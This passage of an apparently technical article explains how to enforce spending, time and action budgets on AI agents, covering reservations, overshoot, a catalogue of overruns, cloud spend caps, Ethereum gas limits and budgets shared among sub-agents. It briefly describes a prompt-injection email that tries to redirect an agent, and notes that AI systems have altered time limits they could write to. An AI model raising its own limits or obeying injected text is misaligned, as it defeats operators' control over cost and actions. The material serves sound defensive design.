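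Unlike lowering a process's own limit, narrowing a key leaves the original key working. Niki Niyikiza (2026) confirmed this in a mailing-list reply to a reviewer, Neil Madden, and said it is deliberate because the first agent may need to keep working or make further copies. The sub-agent can't use the original without the first agent's private key, so the scheme restrains the agent that receives the narrower key but not the agent that made it. A $50 maximum also doesn't limit the number of payments, and a service that checks each request in isolation has no running total, so someone would still have to keep count.

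### What it costs to settle permissions in advance

An agent that can't gain permissions will sometimes fail at a task it could otherwise have finished. Niyikiza's draft cites CaMeL, a system that gives some idea of how often this happens. Debenedetti and colleagues describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

In CaMeL, a model writes a short program from the user's request before any model reads an email or a web page. Separate software then runs the program and checks each tool call against rules that people wrote beforehand. Text from an email or web page can supply a value, such as an address, but it cannot add a step to the program. If an email says "forward all invoices to this account", the agent does not forward them, because the program has no such step.

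On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. Completing seven fewer tasks in every hundred seems a modest sacrifice for an agent that handles money or private email. Some of the additional failures may have come from the difficulty of writing a whole task as a program rather than from the restrictions. Results also vary a lot between tasks. The approach works well for paying a known bill but badly for a request to "do whatever this email asks", because nobody can list the necessary steps before reading the email.

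### Why several limits work together

Since each unit misses something, budget setters usually need several. For the battery-recycling agent, a reasonable set might look like this:

| Limit | Setting | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost | $10 | A search that goes on too long |
| Model calls | 100 | A loop of very cheap steps |
| Clock time | 2 hours | A command that hangs and costs nothing |
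| Paid databases | $5 | Charges that the model's cost leaves out |
| Emails | 1, to the user only | Spam, and leaks by email |
| Payments and deletions | 0 | Losses that nobody can reverse |

Ye and Tan end a run as soon as it exhausts any one of its budgets. The alternative would be to let agents trade one budget for another, and that would defeat the purpose. Having $9 left for tokens does not make it any safer to delete a customer's files. They summarise the state of a run with a single number,

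max over *i* of c_i(t) / b_i,

which is the largest fraction of any budget that the agent has used so far, with elapsed time included as one of the budgets. When it reaches 1, the run is over.

That rule needs a small correction for actions. Ye and Tan's formal condition for stopping is c_i ≥ b_i, so a run with a budget of zero payments would stop before its first step, because zero used equals zero allowed. An agent with one permitted email would stop as soon as it sent the email, perhaps before saving its report. The enforcer can avoid both problems by stopping the run only when the agent attempts a step that would exceed the cap.

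Adding limits also increases the chance of stopping a good run. Suppose each of five limits would stop 2% of good runs. If the limits were independent, together they would stop nearly 10%. The real figure is probably lower, because cost, tokens and model calls tend to rise together, so their limits would often stop the same runs. A budget setter can reduce the problem by choosing one main limit, such as cost, and setting the call and time limits loosely enough that only a malfunctioning agent would reach them. There is less reason to set loose limits on payments and deletions, since an agent comparing recycling rules doesn't need to make either.

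It is less obvious that an attempt at a forbidden action should end the whole run. The enforcer could instead refuse the action and let the agent continue. In OpenBSD, a violation normally kills the program, but a developer can choose to have it receive an error message instead. Refusing the action saves the work when the attempt was an innocent mistake, but it also lets the agent look for another way to do the same thing, such as posting a file to a website after the enforcer has blocked an email. Ending the run prevents this, so it is safer when the agent can run its own code and the enforcer may not recognise the second attempt.

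## Measuring use and refusing the next step

An enforcer can easily cap payments because each request includes the amount. Capping model costs is harder because the length of a reply depends on what the model writes. As Ye and Tan point out, software can't determine how many tokens a call will use until the call has finished. The enforcer for the battery-recycling agent refused step 57 because it would cost about 35 cents, but a real enforcer would not have had that figure in advance.

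But it could have calculated the most the step might cost. The text going into the model already exists, so software can measure it, and providers let the caller set a maximum length for the reply. Multiplying each length by its price and adding the results gives an upper limit on the call's cost.

### Reserving before a step and settling afterwards

An enforcer that uses this upper limit keeps two running totals. One is S, the money spent on finished steps. The other is R, the money it has set aside for steps still in progress. With a cap of B, it handles each new step as follows:

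1. Estimate e, the most the step could cost.
2. Refuse the step if S + R + e is greater than B.
3. Otherwise, add e to R and let the step begin.
4. When the step ends, subtract e from R and add the actual charge to S.

The amount set aside is called a reservation, and replacing it with the actual charge is called settlement. The enforcer must check the total and record the reservation in a single operation, or two sub-agents asking at the same time could both pass the check.

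The total S + R starts at zero. A new reservation can raise it to B at most, and settlement never raises it if the actual charge is no more than e, so spending can't exceed the cap. The guarantee depends on that condition, and most of the practical difficulties come from it.

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) includes a short proof of the same kind for a limit on extra running time, but there a task's whole reservation counts as used even if the task finishes early. This wastes some of the budget, but it means no one has to trust a report of how much time the task used.

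In the battery-recycling example, suppose the enforcer limits each reply to 4,000 tokens, which would cost 6 cents. After 55 steps the agent has spent $9.65 and has 35 cents left. Step 56 would cost 34 cents for reading and up to 6 cents for writing, so the enforcer refuses it. The run ends one step sooner than it would if the exact cost were known in advance. With a limit of 64,000 tokens per reply, the enforcer would have to set aside 96 cents for writing at each step, and the run would end after 53 steps with about a dollar unspent.

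Instead of refusing the next step, the enforcer could lower the limit on the length of the reply. After 55 steps, the remaining money would pay for reading the history and writing about 760 tokens. The model usually writes 500, so the step would probably succeed with a limit of 760. *MeterRouter* (2026) takes this approach in a system for choosing models within a budget. The system converts the remaining money into a limit on the next reply, rules out any model for which the money would not cover a reply of a set minimum length, and holds back enough for the next agent to act. However, a reply can hit its limit in the middle of a sentence or a tool request, and the agent then pays for text it can't use.

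Settlement needs a rule for steps that fail. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents that handles two kinds of failure differently. If the software can establish that a request never left, it releases the reservation. If the request may have reached the provider but no answer came back, the software charges the full reservation unless it has a better measurement, and it does not repeat the request automatically. This is cautious because the provider may have done the work and billed for it before the connection dropped.

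### What happens when the check comes afterwards

Many products use a simpler method. They add up the cost of finished calls and refuse new ones once the total reaches the cap. Calls already in progress are allowed to finish, so the total can end up above the cap. If k calls are in progress and each can cost at most m, the overshoot is at most

k × m.

Suppose an agent with a $10 cap has spent $9.99 and starts eight calls at once, each costing up to $0.60. The recorded total is below $10 when each call begins, so the enforcer allows all eight. They can add $4.80, bringing the total to $14.79. An enforcer that reserved $0.60 for each call would have refused all eight.

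An enforcer that checks afterwards could offer the same protection by refusing new calls once spending reaches $5.20, which leaves room for eight expensive calls. But if the agent usually makes one call at a time, nearly half the budget would go unused. Reservations avoid this because they hold money back only for calls that are running.

For an agent that makes one call at a time, the overshoot is at most the cost of one call, which may not matter much. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a cap of this kind for agents that run on the company's servers. It warns that a session with a 50-cent cap can end at 53 cents, and that the overshoot can reach the cost of one model request per active thread. Customers can raise or remove the cap during the session, so it is a raisable budget.

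The overshoot can be large compared with a very small cap. A developer who blogs as LinuxJedi gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a budget of one cent and asked for a 2,000-word essay on bees. The agent stopped with an error after spending 8.4 cents. It had written only 48 tokens, so nearly all the money was spent on reading roughly 32,000 tokens of instructions and other background. Ye and Tan report a bigger overshoot in absolute terms. In one of their trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time their software stopped it. They reasonably count this as a success because the software caught a runaway agent, but the agent still used 40% more than its limit.

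The word "hard" doesn't indicate which method a product uses. For example, liter-llm, a library for sending requests to different models, offers a "hard" spending limit. Its source code describes this limit as best-effort when several requests run at once, because the library records each cost after the response.

### A catalogue of overruns

The eleven-day loop and the runaway accounting agent are only two anecdotes. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) covers a broader set of cases. Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, searched public bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub and counted 63 confirmed overruns in 21 projects between 2023 and April 2026.

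Khan began with agent software that had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. A project qualified if it offered any cost or token limit, or if the title of one of its bug reports mentioned runaway spending. He then searched for phrases such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit", and kept 110 reports that described a loss, explained how a failure happened or showed a maintainer acknowledging the problem. Besides the 63 overruns, there were 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken control, 14 requests for new budget features and 5 borderline cases.

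Many of the losses were modest. The largest, reported by a single user, was about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, which kept repeating the process it uses to shorten its own history. In one case, an image converted into text exceeded a model's input limit 31-fold. In another, a component meant to observe an agent's work sent up to two million tokens to a model in a single call.

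Khan sorted all 110 reports by what had gone wrong:

| Type of failure | Reports | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps retrying | 27 | 12 |
| Users can't see the true cost | 22 | 9 |
| The text sent to the model keeps growing | 13 | 7 |
| Stored data grows | 13 | 5 |
| A budget control is missing or broken | 12 | 6 |
| Work passed to several agents multiplies the cost | 11 | 6 |
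| The software ignores a setting meant for the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images or other media inflate the cost | 6 | 2 |

These categories are only a rough guide. When a second person independently sorted the same reports, their agreement with Khan had a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many reports fit more than one category. For example, an agent may retry endlessly because the software ignored the retry limit that was set.

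The two coders agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.84, when they labelled reports as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements or feature requests. But that doesn't confirm Khan's figure of 63 confirmed overruns, which comes from a separate grouping that readers can't reproduce by filtering the published labels. In his data, 82 reports are labelled as bugs. It is safer to say that the catalogue contains several dozen overruns.

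The catalogue also cannot show how common overruns are, as Khan acknowledges. He searched for projects and reports that mentioned the problem, so he was bound to find it. Estimating how often agents overspend would require the total number of runs and the number that went over budget, and bug reports provide neither. They also leave out closed commercial products and people who paid the bill without complaining. The number of reports rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but agent use also grew.

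Khan tried to reduce the bias in his choice of projects by taking 20 popular agent projects without regard to whether they mentioned budgets. He collected 3,461 of their bug reports and read 186. Twelve of the 20 projects had at least one relevant report. One person classified all the reports, and many of the judgements relied on a title and a first comment. Still, the result suggests that the same problems occur in projects he did not select for having them.

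### Testing reservations

Khan also wrote a program that reserves money before each call, and tested it on a retry loop from the catalogue. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and had a two-cent cap. Khan's program stayed within the cap in all 30 runs, while each of five other controls went over it in all 30.

That comparison slightly favors the program, because three of the other controls, from the agent toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limit only the number of steps. The other two limit spending. One was a budget check that Khan added to LangGraph, and the other was LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many model providers. Both add up the cost after each call, so they let through the call that crossed the cap, as the k × m bound predicts for a single call in progress.

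The 30 runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Khan turned off the randomness in the model's replies, which made the runs nearly identical. He acknowledges that they are closer to one observation than to 30. A better test used 160 runs on two models at four levels of randomness. In those runs, the program never exceeded the cap or refused a call it should have allowed.

Khan wrote the program in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can prevent code from copying a budget or spending it twice. This protection is useful when several agents share a budget, but it made no difference for a single agent. A four-line Python counter using the same estimates also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs, so developers can get the benefit of reservations without switching languages.

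The estimates matter much more. Khan also tested a Python simulation of his method that predicted cost more crudely. Its reservations were too small, so with a cap of about half a cent, it spent 168% of the cap on Anthropic's model and 153% on one hosted by Groq.

An enforcer can also avoid overshoot by refusing every call. At that same half-cent cap, the Rust program refused even the first call to Claude Haiku 4.5, so the agent could do no work. In another comparison, an agent made eight calls for about half a cent without protection, but only two when the program applied that sum as a cap. Such tiny budgets exaggerate the problem because a single conservative reservation can exceed the whole cap. The same reservation would be a negligible part of a $10 budget.

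### The price of a cautious estimate

Khan's default method bases its estimate on the number of bytes in the text sent to the model. A byte is roughly one letter in English, and a token usually covers several, so the byte count is normally a safe upper limit on the token count. The estimate can still be too low, because a provider may add text to a request, for instance to explain the available tools to the model. In the worst case Khan found, Anthropic counted 1.88 times as many tokens as the estimate. He therefore doubles the estimate for Anthropic's models, which leaves a margin of only about 6% over that worst case.

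Because of this caution, the program typically reserves four to six times what a call costs. Across 5,190 calls, the average reservation was 6.2 times the actual cost, but the median was only 2.5 times, so a minority of calls with very large reservations pulled up the average.

If the enforcer refunds the unused part of each reservation after the call, a large reservation mainly stops the run a little early, without making the work more expensive. In Khan's test on Rig, an agent toolkit written in Rust, an agent with 40 small tasks and a cap of 5 cents completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the program refused the other 18. The completed tasks had cost about 0.18 cents each on average, but the program reserved 5.6 times that for each task, or about 1.04 cents, and only 0.96 cents remained. That would have paid for about five more tasks at their average cost. Without refunds, the agent would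 have completed only about four tasks in total.

Reservations can also tie up money if a company pays its provider in advance. In Khan's example, a company runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average cost of 50 cents each. It spends $500 a day but would have to commit about $3,000 to reservations. A company that pays at the end of the month doesn't have this problem.

Two methods reduce the excess. An estimator that adjusts to observed costs lowers the median reservation to 2.1 times the actual cost without slowing the agent. Counting the tokens exactly lowers it to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but each count takes 0.9 to 1.7 seconds. Over the 56 steps of the battery-recycling run, that would add about 50 to 100 seconds, which matters little in a research task but would annoy a customer waiting in a chat window.

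An enforcer could avoid most of the delay by using the rough estimate and requesting an exact count only when it would otherwise refuse a step. In the Rig test, this would probably have recovered most of the five lost tasks.

### What can break the count

Even a perfect procedure fails if its inputs are wrong. The provider's bill is the most authoritative number, but it often arrives after the run is over. An enforcer therefore has to rely on a price list and the token counts returned with each reply, and both can be misleading.

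**Hidden reasoning.** OpenAI's *Reasoning models* says that customers are billed for reasoning tokens even though the API doesn't show them. Anthropic likewise charges for a model's full reasoning when it shows the customer only a summary. An enforcer that counted only the visible text could greatly undercount use, since Khan puts the hidden part at between 5 and 50 times the visible part.

Khan also argues that the limit on a reply's length doesn't cover reasoning, which would leave the enforcer with no safe estimate. The providers' own guidance contradicts this, at least in ordinary cases. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* counts reasoning towards the reply limit, as does OpenAI guidance quoted in a post on its forum, *Limiting maximum number of reasoning tokens*. But Anthropic's 2025 documentation makes an exception for models that reason between tool calls, whose reasoning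 allowance could extend to the entire 200,000 tokens they could handle at once. At $15 per million tokens, a safe reservation for one such call would be $3. Reservations are therefore still possible for reasoning models, but they may be very large. Khan observed some that were 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

Most enforcers turn tokens into dollars with a stored price list. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, estimates costs from a list that came with the software. Anthropic warns that these estimates can be wrong if prices have changed since then or if the software doesn't recognise a newer model. If real prices are 20% higher than the list, a $10 cap permits $12 of spending, and the enforcer's records won't show the excess. Anthropic's session budgets use public list prices, so a customer with a discount reaches the cap before spending the full amount.

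**Interrupted and failed calls.** A provider normally reports the number of tokens at the end of a reply. If someone cancels the reply halfway through, the report may never arrive, but the customer still pays for what the model wrote. After a crash, the final report in Anthropic's toolkit may show a cost of zero. Zhang's software solves both problems by charging the full reservation whenever the outcome is unknown.

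Retries are easy to miss as well. In a forum post, *128k output tokens spike on narrative generation calls on gpt-5.2*, a developer described being billed for about 256,000 tokens that never appeared in his records. His software retried failed calls up to three times but recorded only the successful ones. Retries can't fully explain the bill, because he had limited each reply to 300 tokens, so three attempts should have produced 900 at most. But with the failed calls missing, his records didn't help him find the cause.

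**Inaccurate reports.** Khan simulated providers that report less use than they charge for. When the reports showed half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap, by an average of 14%. When they showed a fifth, every session went over, by an average of 138%. The sessions went over because the enforcer refunded money at settlement that had already been spent. Without refunds, all these sessions would have stayed within the cap, because the reservations were large enough to cover the true cost.

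Checking the provider's billing records during the run also helps. When Khan's simulated enforcer corrected its total after every three calls, the average overshoot in the second case fell from 138% to 23%. Many providers don't update their records quickly enough for this to work.

**Tools billed by other companies.** A model provider has no record of what an agent buys from other companies. Anthropic lists its own web searches, at $10 per thousand, and session running time, at eight cents an hour, among the charges that count toward a session budget, but not a subscription database that the agent reaches through a customer's own tool. The enforcer can treat such a tool like a model call if the customer supplies a maximum price for each use. If nobody knows the maximum, the only safe choice is to refuse the call. Anthropic similarly rejects any new session that combines a budget with a model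 that has no public price.

**A missing counter.** The stored total can be unavailable. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, a gateway set up without a database skips its overall budget check and continues to serve requests, logging one warning at startup. This keeps customers' applications running, but a budget meant to stop a runaway agent should refuse every call until the counter is available again.

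### Counting a whole run

Even an accurate count may not measure what a single run spends. Companies often set a monthly limit on an API key, the password a program uses to reach a model. Microsoft, which published a cost-control system called TokenOps in August 2026, argues that such limits can't stop a runaway agent because they act on a total that is known only after the run has finished. That is true of limits based on monthly bills, though some gateways keep a live total for each key. Even then, one key may serve hundreds of runs, and one run may use several keys. A single bad run could use up the allowance for every run that shares its key, or spread its spending across so many keys that it never reached a limit.

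TokenOps gives each run an ID and attaches it to every call, including calls by other agents on the same task. All costs go into one shared record. Microsoft's first version kept a separate count for each agent, so two agents with a joint cap of $2 could spend $4 between them.

Before each call, TokenOps compares the call's maximum cost with what the run has left. It can refuse the call, switch to a cheaper model, shorten the prompt or limit the reply. It starts using these last three measures when a run has spent about 80% of its budget. It halts the run only as a last resort, because stopping a legitimate run would cause an outage. Other rules look for repeated actions, malformed tool requests and too many calls at once. All the rules are ordinary code, because Microsoft did not want a model deciding whether to stop itself.

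Sharing one record among agents on different computers takes time. In its strict mode, TokenOps checks the shared record before every call, which adds a trip across the network. By default, it checks a local copy and updates the shared record after the call. This is faster, but the copy can be out of date, so agents working at the same time can still exceed the budget together. The strict mode is the better choice when the cap must be firm.

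Microsoft compared TokenOps with no cost control in 27 trials. The average cost fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. At most one run can have failed because TokenOps halted it, so nearly all of the saving must have come from changing the calls, for example by using cheaper models. The trials therefore barely tested how well TokenOps stops a runaway agent. Microsoft measured completion and cost but not correctness, so the cheaper runs may have given worse answers. Comparing TokenOps with a plain cap would have been more informative.

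TokenOps also lets an operator resume a run after it halts, so even its strict mode does not provide a fixed budget.

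## Keeping the limit out of reach until the run ends

To turn TokenOps into a fixed budget, an engineer would have to leave out the option to resume a halted run, then look for every other way a run could continue past its cap. The engineer would need to decide where the software stores the cap, which credentials (passwords or digital keys) allow changes to it, and what event unlocks it.

### Who might raise a cap

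The model, the operator, or the provider could raise a cap during a run. The model would do so through the agent's tools. The operator is the person or company that launched the agent, and usually also sets the budget. The provider is the company that runs the model or the enforcer on its servers.

AI systems have altered time limits that they had write access to, so an agent must not be able to change its own limit. The program that enforces the limit should run under a separate account, preferably on a separate machine, and the agent should have no credentials that would let it change the limit.

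It is harder to stop the operator from raising the limit, because she already has access to the system that enforces it. A company that runs its own enforcement software can always rewrite and restart it. But the restriction only has to last as long as the run. If changing the limit takes two administrators an hour, the budget is fixed in practice for a ten-minute run but not for one that lasts all weekend. The operator could also use a provider that gives customers no way to raise a limit mid-run, although the provider's own staff might still be able to.

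| Where the cap is | Can the model raise it? | Can the operator? | Can the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file on the computer where the agent works | Yes, unless the agent's account can't write to it | Yes | Not involved |
| A gateway that the operator runs | No, if the agent has no administrator's key | Yes | Not involved |
| The provider's servers, with a way for customers to change it | No, if the agent lacks the operator's key | Yes | Yes |
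| The provider's servers, with no way for customers to change it | No | No | Yes |
| A public network whose computers check one another | No | No | No single computer can |

The recorded spending needs the same protection as the cap, because the agent can spend whatever remains between the two. If an agent has used its whole budget, resetting the record to zero has the same effect as doubling the cap. A reset can happen unintentionally. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a cap on each session, which the gateway enforces by refusing further calls. By default, however, the record of a session's spending expires after an hour. If the record expired every hour, two agents sharing a $5 cap could spend about $1,320 in an eleven-day loop without anyone raising the cap. The price list and the clock need protection for the same reason.

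None of this should stop the operator from tightening the limit or cancelling the run. If she asks for a new cap b′ while the current cap is b, the enforcer can set the cap to

min(b, b′),

which accepts any reduction and ignores any increase. When the run ends, the enforcer should cancel the agent's credentials before it unlocks the cap. Otherwise a program that the agent left running could use the next run's money.

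### Ethereum's gas limit

The Ethereum network has long used a limit that binds all three parties. Its computers keep a shared record of accounts and run small programs, called smart contracts, that can change the record. Anyone can pay to run one by sending the network a transaction. A program stuck in an endless loop would tie up every computer that tried to run it, and there is no general way to tell in advance whether a program will finish. Each transaction therefore includes a limit on how much computing it may use.

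Ethereum measures computing in gas, and its rules set how much gas each operation uses. According to *Gas and fees*, a guide on Ethereum's website, a transaction uses 21,000 gas before any code runs. Putting a number into short-term memory then uses 3 gas, while writing one to a new place in permanent storage uses 22,100. The sender chooses the gas limit and the highest price she will pay for each unit of gas in ether, Ethereum's currency. The most she can pay in fees is the gas limit multiplied by that price.

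The guide's example is a program that stores the number 42, which takes a little over 43,100 gas. The result depends on the limit the sender has chosen:

- With a limit of 50,000, the program finishes and the sender gets back about 6,900 gas.
- With a limit of 40,000, the program has just under 19,000 gas left when it reaches the 22,100-gas write. The network stops it, undoes its changes and charges for all 40,000 gas.
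- With a limit of 20,000, the transaction can't cover the opening charge. The network rejects it without running anything and charges nothing.

The network keeps the fee in the second case because its computers have done the work. If failed transactions were free, an attacker could use them to waste the network's time. An early description of the design, the Ethereum Foundation's *the latest evm ethereum is a trust free closure system* (2014), gives two other advantages. Before the computers start processing a transaction, they have an upper limit on the gas it can consume. Contract writers can also worry less about saboteurs sending dummy transactions to run up a contract's fees, because the sender now pays.

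This is a form of reservation and settlement, since the sender sets aside the whole amount at the start and gets back what the program doesn't use. It works better here than for language models because the price of each operation is known before the network carries it out, so the program can't exceed the amount set aside.

The sender signs the transaction, including its gas limit, with a digital key, so changing the limit would invalidate the signature. The running program can read how much gas remains, but no instruction gives it more. The network's computers also check one another's results, so if one allowed extra gas, the others would reject its result. To try again with a higher limit, the sender must send a new transaction, just as the user of a research agent with a fixed budget would have to start a new run. Even then, Ethereum caps each transaction's limit at about 16.8 million gas.

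Ethereum's developers can still change the price of an operation. *EIP-150*, a 2016 change to the network's rules, raised the price of calling another contract from 40 gas to 700. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that another set of price changes is due on a test network on 15 December 2026. New prices never apply to a transaction that is already running, but after a price rise, a gas limit that was large enough last year may be too small. A dollar cap on an AI agent, by contrast, tends to become looser as models get cheaper.

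*EIP-150* also made sure that a contract always has some gas left after calling another one. A caller can choose how much gas to pass on. Before the change, asking for more than was available caused an out-of-gas error. Since then, a caller with N units available has been able to pass on at most

N − ⌊N/64⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. A caller with 64,000 gas can pass on 63,000 and must keep 1,000. If the second contract runs out, the network undoes that contract's changes, and the first can carry on with what it kept. The rule also limits long chains of calls, since the tenth contract in a chain can receive at most 87% of the original gas and the hundredth at most 21%. Beregszaszi, Bylica and colleagues (2023), in *EIP-7069*, proposed new call instructions that remove the caller's choice of amount and rely on this rule alone.

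One 64th of a budget is not enough to do much. The caller that kept 1,000 gas couldn't store a new number with it. An agent that held back one 64th of a $10 budget would have about 16 cents, enough for an early step of the battery-recycling run but not for one of the last steps, which cost about 35 cents each. An agent that needs to write up its findings would have to hold back more.

Agents can't copy Ethereum's way of undoing changes either. The network can restore its own record because that record contains everything a transaction changes, but no enforcer can unsend an email. The user of a research agent would also want to keep the notes from an unfinished run. The useful part of the design for agents is setting the limit in the request itself and providing no way to change it during execution.

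### Anthropic's session budgets

Anthropic's session budgets, introduced in July 2026, also start with a number the customer sets in advance. A session is one agent's conversation and working files on Anthropic's servers, and the customer can attach a budget only when creating it. After that, the budget works very differently from a gas limit.

Anthropic lets the customer raise or lower the cap as often as she likes until the session is terminated, provided the new figure is above what the session has already spent. She can also remove the cap, but then she can't put it back. Unlike with a Linux hard limit, no other change to a session budget is irreversible.

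Anthropic checks the total before each model request and pauses the session once spending has reached the cap. The paused session keeps its files and history. It accepts only messages that settle work already under way, such as the result of a tool the agent had called, and rejects new instructions. Raising or removing the cap restarts the work automatically.

Avilla (2026), in *Budgets*, demonstrates this with an agent that writes a report on companies selling software-monitoring tools. The agent could search the web and was told to keep researching until it was confident the report was complete. Avilla gave it a deliberately low cap of 10 cents. The agent paused at 12 cents after about 14 seconds, having used tools 11 times and written nothing. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent continued from where it had stopped and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83.

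Most of the first 12 cents probably went to web searches, since the agent had made ten and Anthropic charges a cent for each. A single script appears to have started all ten. Because Anthropic checks the cap only between model requests, a script with fifty searches would presumably have taken the total to 50 cents or more. Limiting searches per script would help, even though the budget setter cares mainly about money.

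The demonstration makes raising a cap look attractive because Avilla deliberately set the original cap too low. The finished report cost 18 times that cap of 10 cents. If the cap had been fixed, the 12 cents spent would have been wasted and there would have been no report. With a fixed cap of $5, the agent would have produced the same report without any intervention. Whether people should be able to raise a cap after a pause depends on how well they choose the first cap and how well they judge requests for more.

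A session's cap can be raised without a person making the decision. Anthropic can notify another program when a session reaches its budget, and Avilla suggests that this program could decide whether to raise the cap. If it always agreed, the budget would not restrain the agent. If it used a model to decide, the operator would have given a model control of the cap, though not necessarily the model doing the task.

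Anthropic already applies a stricter rule to deployments, which are saved configurations that can start many sessions. A customer can change a deployment's budget, but the change affects only sessions that start afterwards. To offer a fixed budget for individual sessions, Anthropic could refuse any increase until the session ended. It already checks every proposed budget against past spending, so also checking it against the previous budget should be a small addition.

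### What other products allow

Claude Code has a dollar limit that is closer to a fixed budget. An operator can set it when launching the agent to work unattended, and Anthropic describes no way to change it while the agent is working. Spending by sub-agents counts towards the limit. Once spending reaches the limit, Claude Code starts no more sub-agents and stops any running in the background.

The limit isn't exact, as the bee essay with a one-cent budget showed. The operator can also resume the conversation with a new limit that excludes earlier spending, so four launches capped at $5 each could cost $20 in total. This is compatible with a fixed budget because each launch is a separate run, but the limit doesn't cover the whole task.

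A prepaid balance can stop an agent without agent-specific software, provided the seller refuses to extend credit. But anyone who can add money can raise the limit, and an automatic top-up raises it without human review. A balance also limits the combined spending of all the runs that draw on it, rather than the spending of each run. Anthropic announced in *Run Claude Code programmatically* that unattended use of Claude Code on its subscription plans would draw on a separate monthly credit from 15 June 2026. This keeps unattended work from using up the allowance for interactive work, but one bad run could still consume the credit that other runs need.

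The large cloud companies also introduced spending caps in 2026. Google Cloud announced its cap on 28 July, and Willison dates the cap from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to 16 September. Both limit a project's monthly spending, which may cover many runs.

On AWS, only a project's owners can manage its spending limit, a feature so far available to a limited number of customers. When spending reaches the limit, AWS pauses the project. An owner can raise or remove the limit at any time with immediate effect, and raising it reactivates the project. The limit must be at least $20 or AWS's cautious estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is greater. If nobody acts within 90 days of a pause, AWS permanently deletes the project's data, so an owner who wants to keep the data has a strong reason to raise the limit.

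Google's cap applies to one service within one project, such as access to its Gemini models. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) reports that caps on AI services take effect within minutes of spending reaching the threshold, and that an authorised user can lift them with a single click. The customer pays for anything the service uses before the cap takes effect. At the average rate of Mandiant's accounting agent, about $830 a minute, even a short delay would be expensive.

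Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that a lifted cap doesn't take effect again that month unless someone edits it to a larger amount. Someone who lifts the cap to allow a few more dollars of work can therefore remove the limit for weeks. Google also lifts the cap automatically at the start of each month, so an agent that was blocked on 30 November could start spending again on 1 December with a full month's allowance. Moving the project to another billing account lifts the block too, and any of these events can happen before a run has ended.

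| Limit | Does it stop use? | Who can raise it? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Code's dollar limit | Yes, but spending can pass the cap | The operator, by launching again | After the run stops |
| Anthropic: session budget | Yes, between model requests | The operator, or a program with the operator's key | Any time before the session is terminated |
| Prepaid balance | Yes, if the seller refuses credit | Anyone who can add money, or an automatic top-up | Any time |
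| AWS: spend limit | Yes, by pausing the project | The project's owners | Any time |
| Google Cloud: spend cap | Yes, by blocking new use of one service after a short delay | Anyone with permission to manage the cap | Any time, and it resets every month |

A company can set permissions on AWS and Google Cloud so that the employee who launches an agent can't raise its limit but a colleague can. Citigroup's hard blocks worked in a similar way. This prevents the person most likely to be impatient from raising the limit, but the company can still raise it while the agent is running.

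Docker, which makes software for packaging and running programs, takes a firmer approach in its tool for running agents. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and working time, which the tool checks between turns. When a run crosses one of these limits, the tool stops it without offering to continue, although it does offer when an agent reaches its step limit. The operator has to edit a configuration file to raise a budget. Docker reasons that people set budgets deliberately, so changing one should take more than answering a dialog box. It is unclear from the documentation whether an edited limit would apply if the operator reopened the same session.

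GitHub made the opposite choice in its toolkit for building agents with Copilot, its coding assistant. GitHub's *Configure a session limit* calls the limit a "soft cap". When a session reaches the limit, the software prompts the user to choose whether to continue. A developer can also set a limit again when resuming the session.

None of these five agent products (Anthropic's session budgets, Claude Code, Docker's tool, GitHub's toolkit and LiteLLM's gateway) has a documented rule against the operator raising a cap mid-run. Claude Code and Docker's tool come closest because reaching the cap ends the run, but both run on computers that the operator may control, and neither company promises that the cap will stay locked. An operator who wants a fixed budget today therefore has to build part of it herself. She could send the agent's calls through a gateway that reserves money before each step,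 keep the spending record until the run ends, and give the only administrator key to a colleague who has agreed not to raise the cap before then.

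## Sharing one budget among sub-agents

A locked cap on one agent does not limit the whole run if that agent can start others. Many agents can hand part of a task to sub-agents, and in Anthropic's toolkit the main agent can call a built-in, general-purpose sub-agent at any time. The operator therefore may not know at launch how many agents will spend her money.

The simplest mistake is to give each new agent a copy of the original cap. Suppose the battery-recycling agent has $10 and starts five sub-agents, one for each country, with $10 each. The run can now spend $60. If each sub-agent starts five more with $10 each, the 31 agents can spend $310 in total, although nobody has raised a cap.

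The remedy is to count everything that an agent and its descendants spend against the cap set at launch. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. If c_j is the amount of a resource that agent j uses, and B is the run's budget for that resource, then

Σ c_j ≤ B,

where the sum covers every agent in the run. The law applies separately to dollars, model calls and every other resource with a budget.

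An enforcer can apply the law one agent at a time by requiring that an agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives its sub-agents never exceed its budget. A sub-agent with $2 can't hand out more than $2, however many sub-agents it starts. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that a whole tree of agents stays within the first agent's budget if every agent obeys this rule and stays within its own limit. The result holds even with retries, because they draw on the same budgets.

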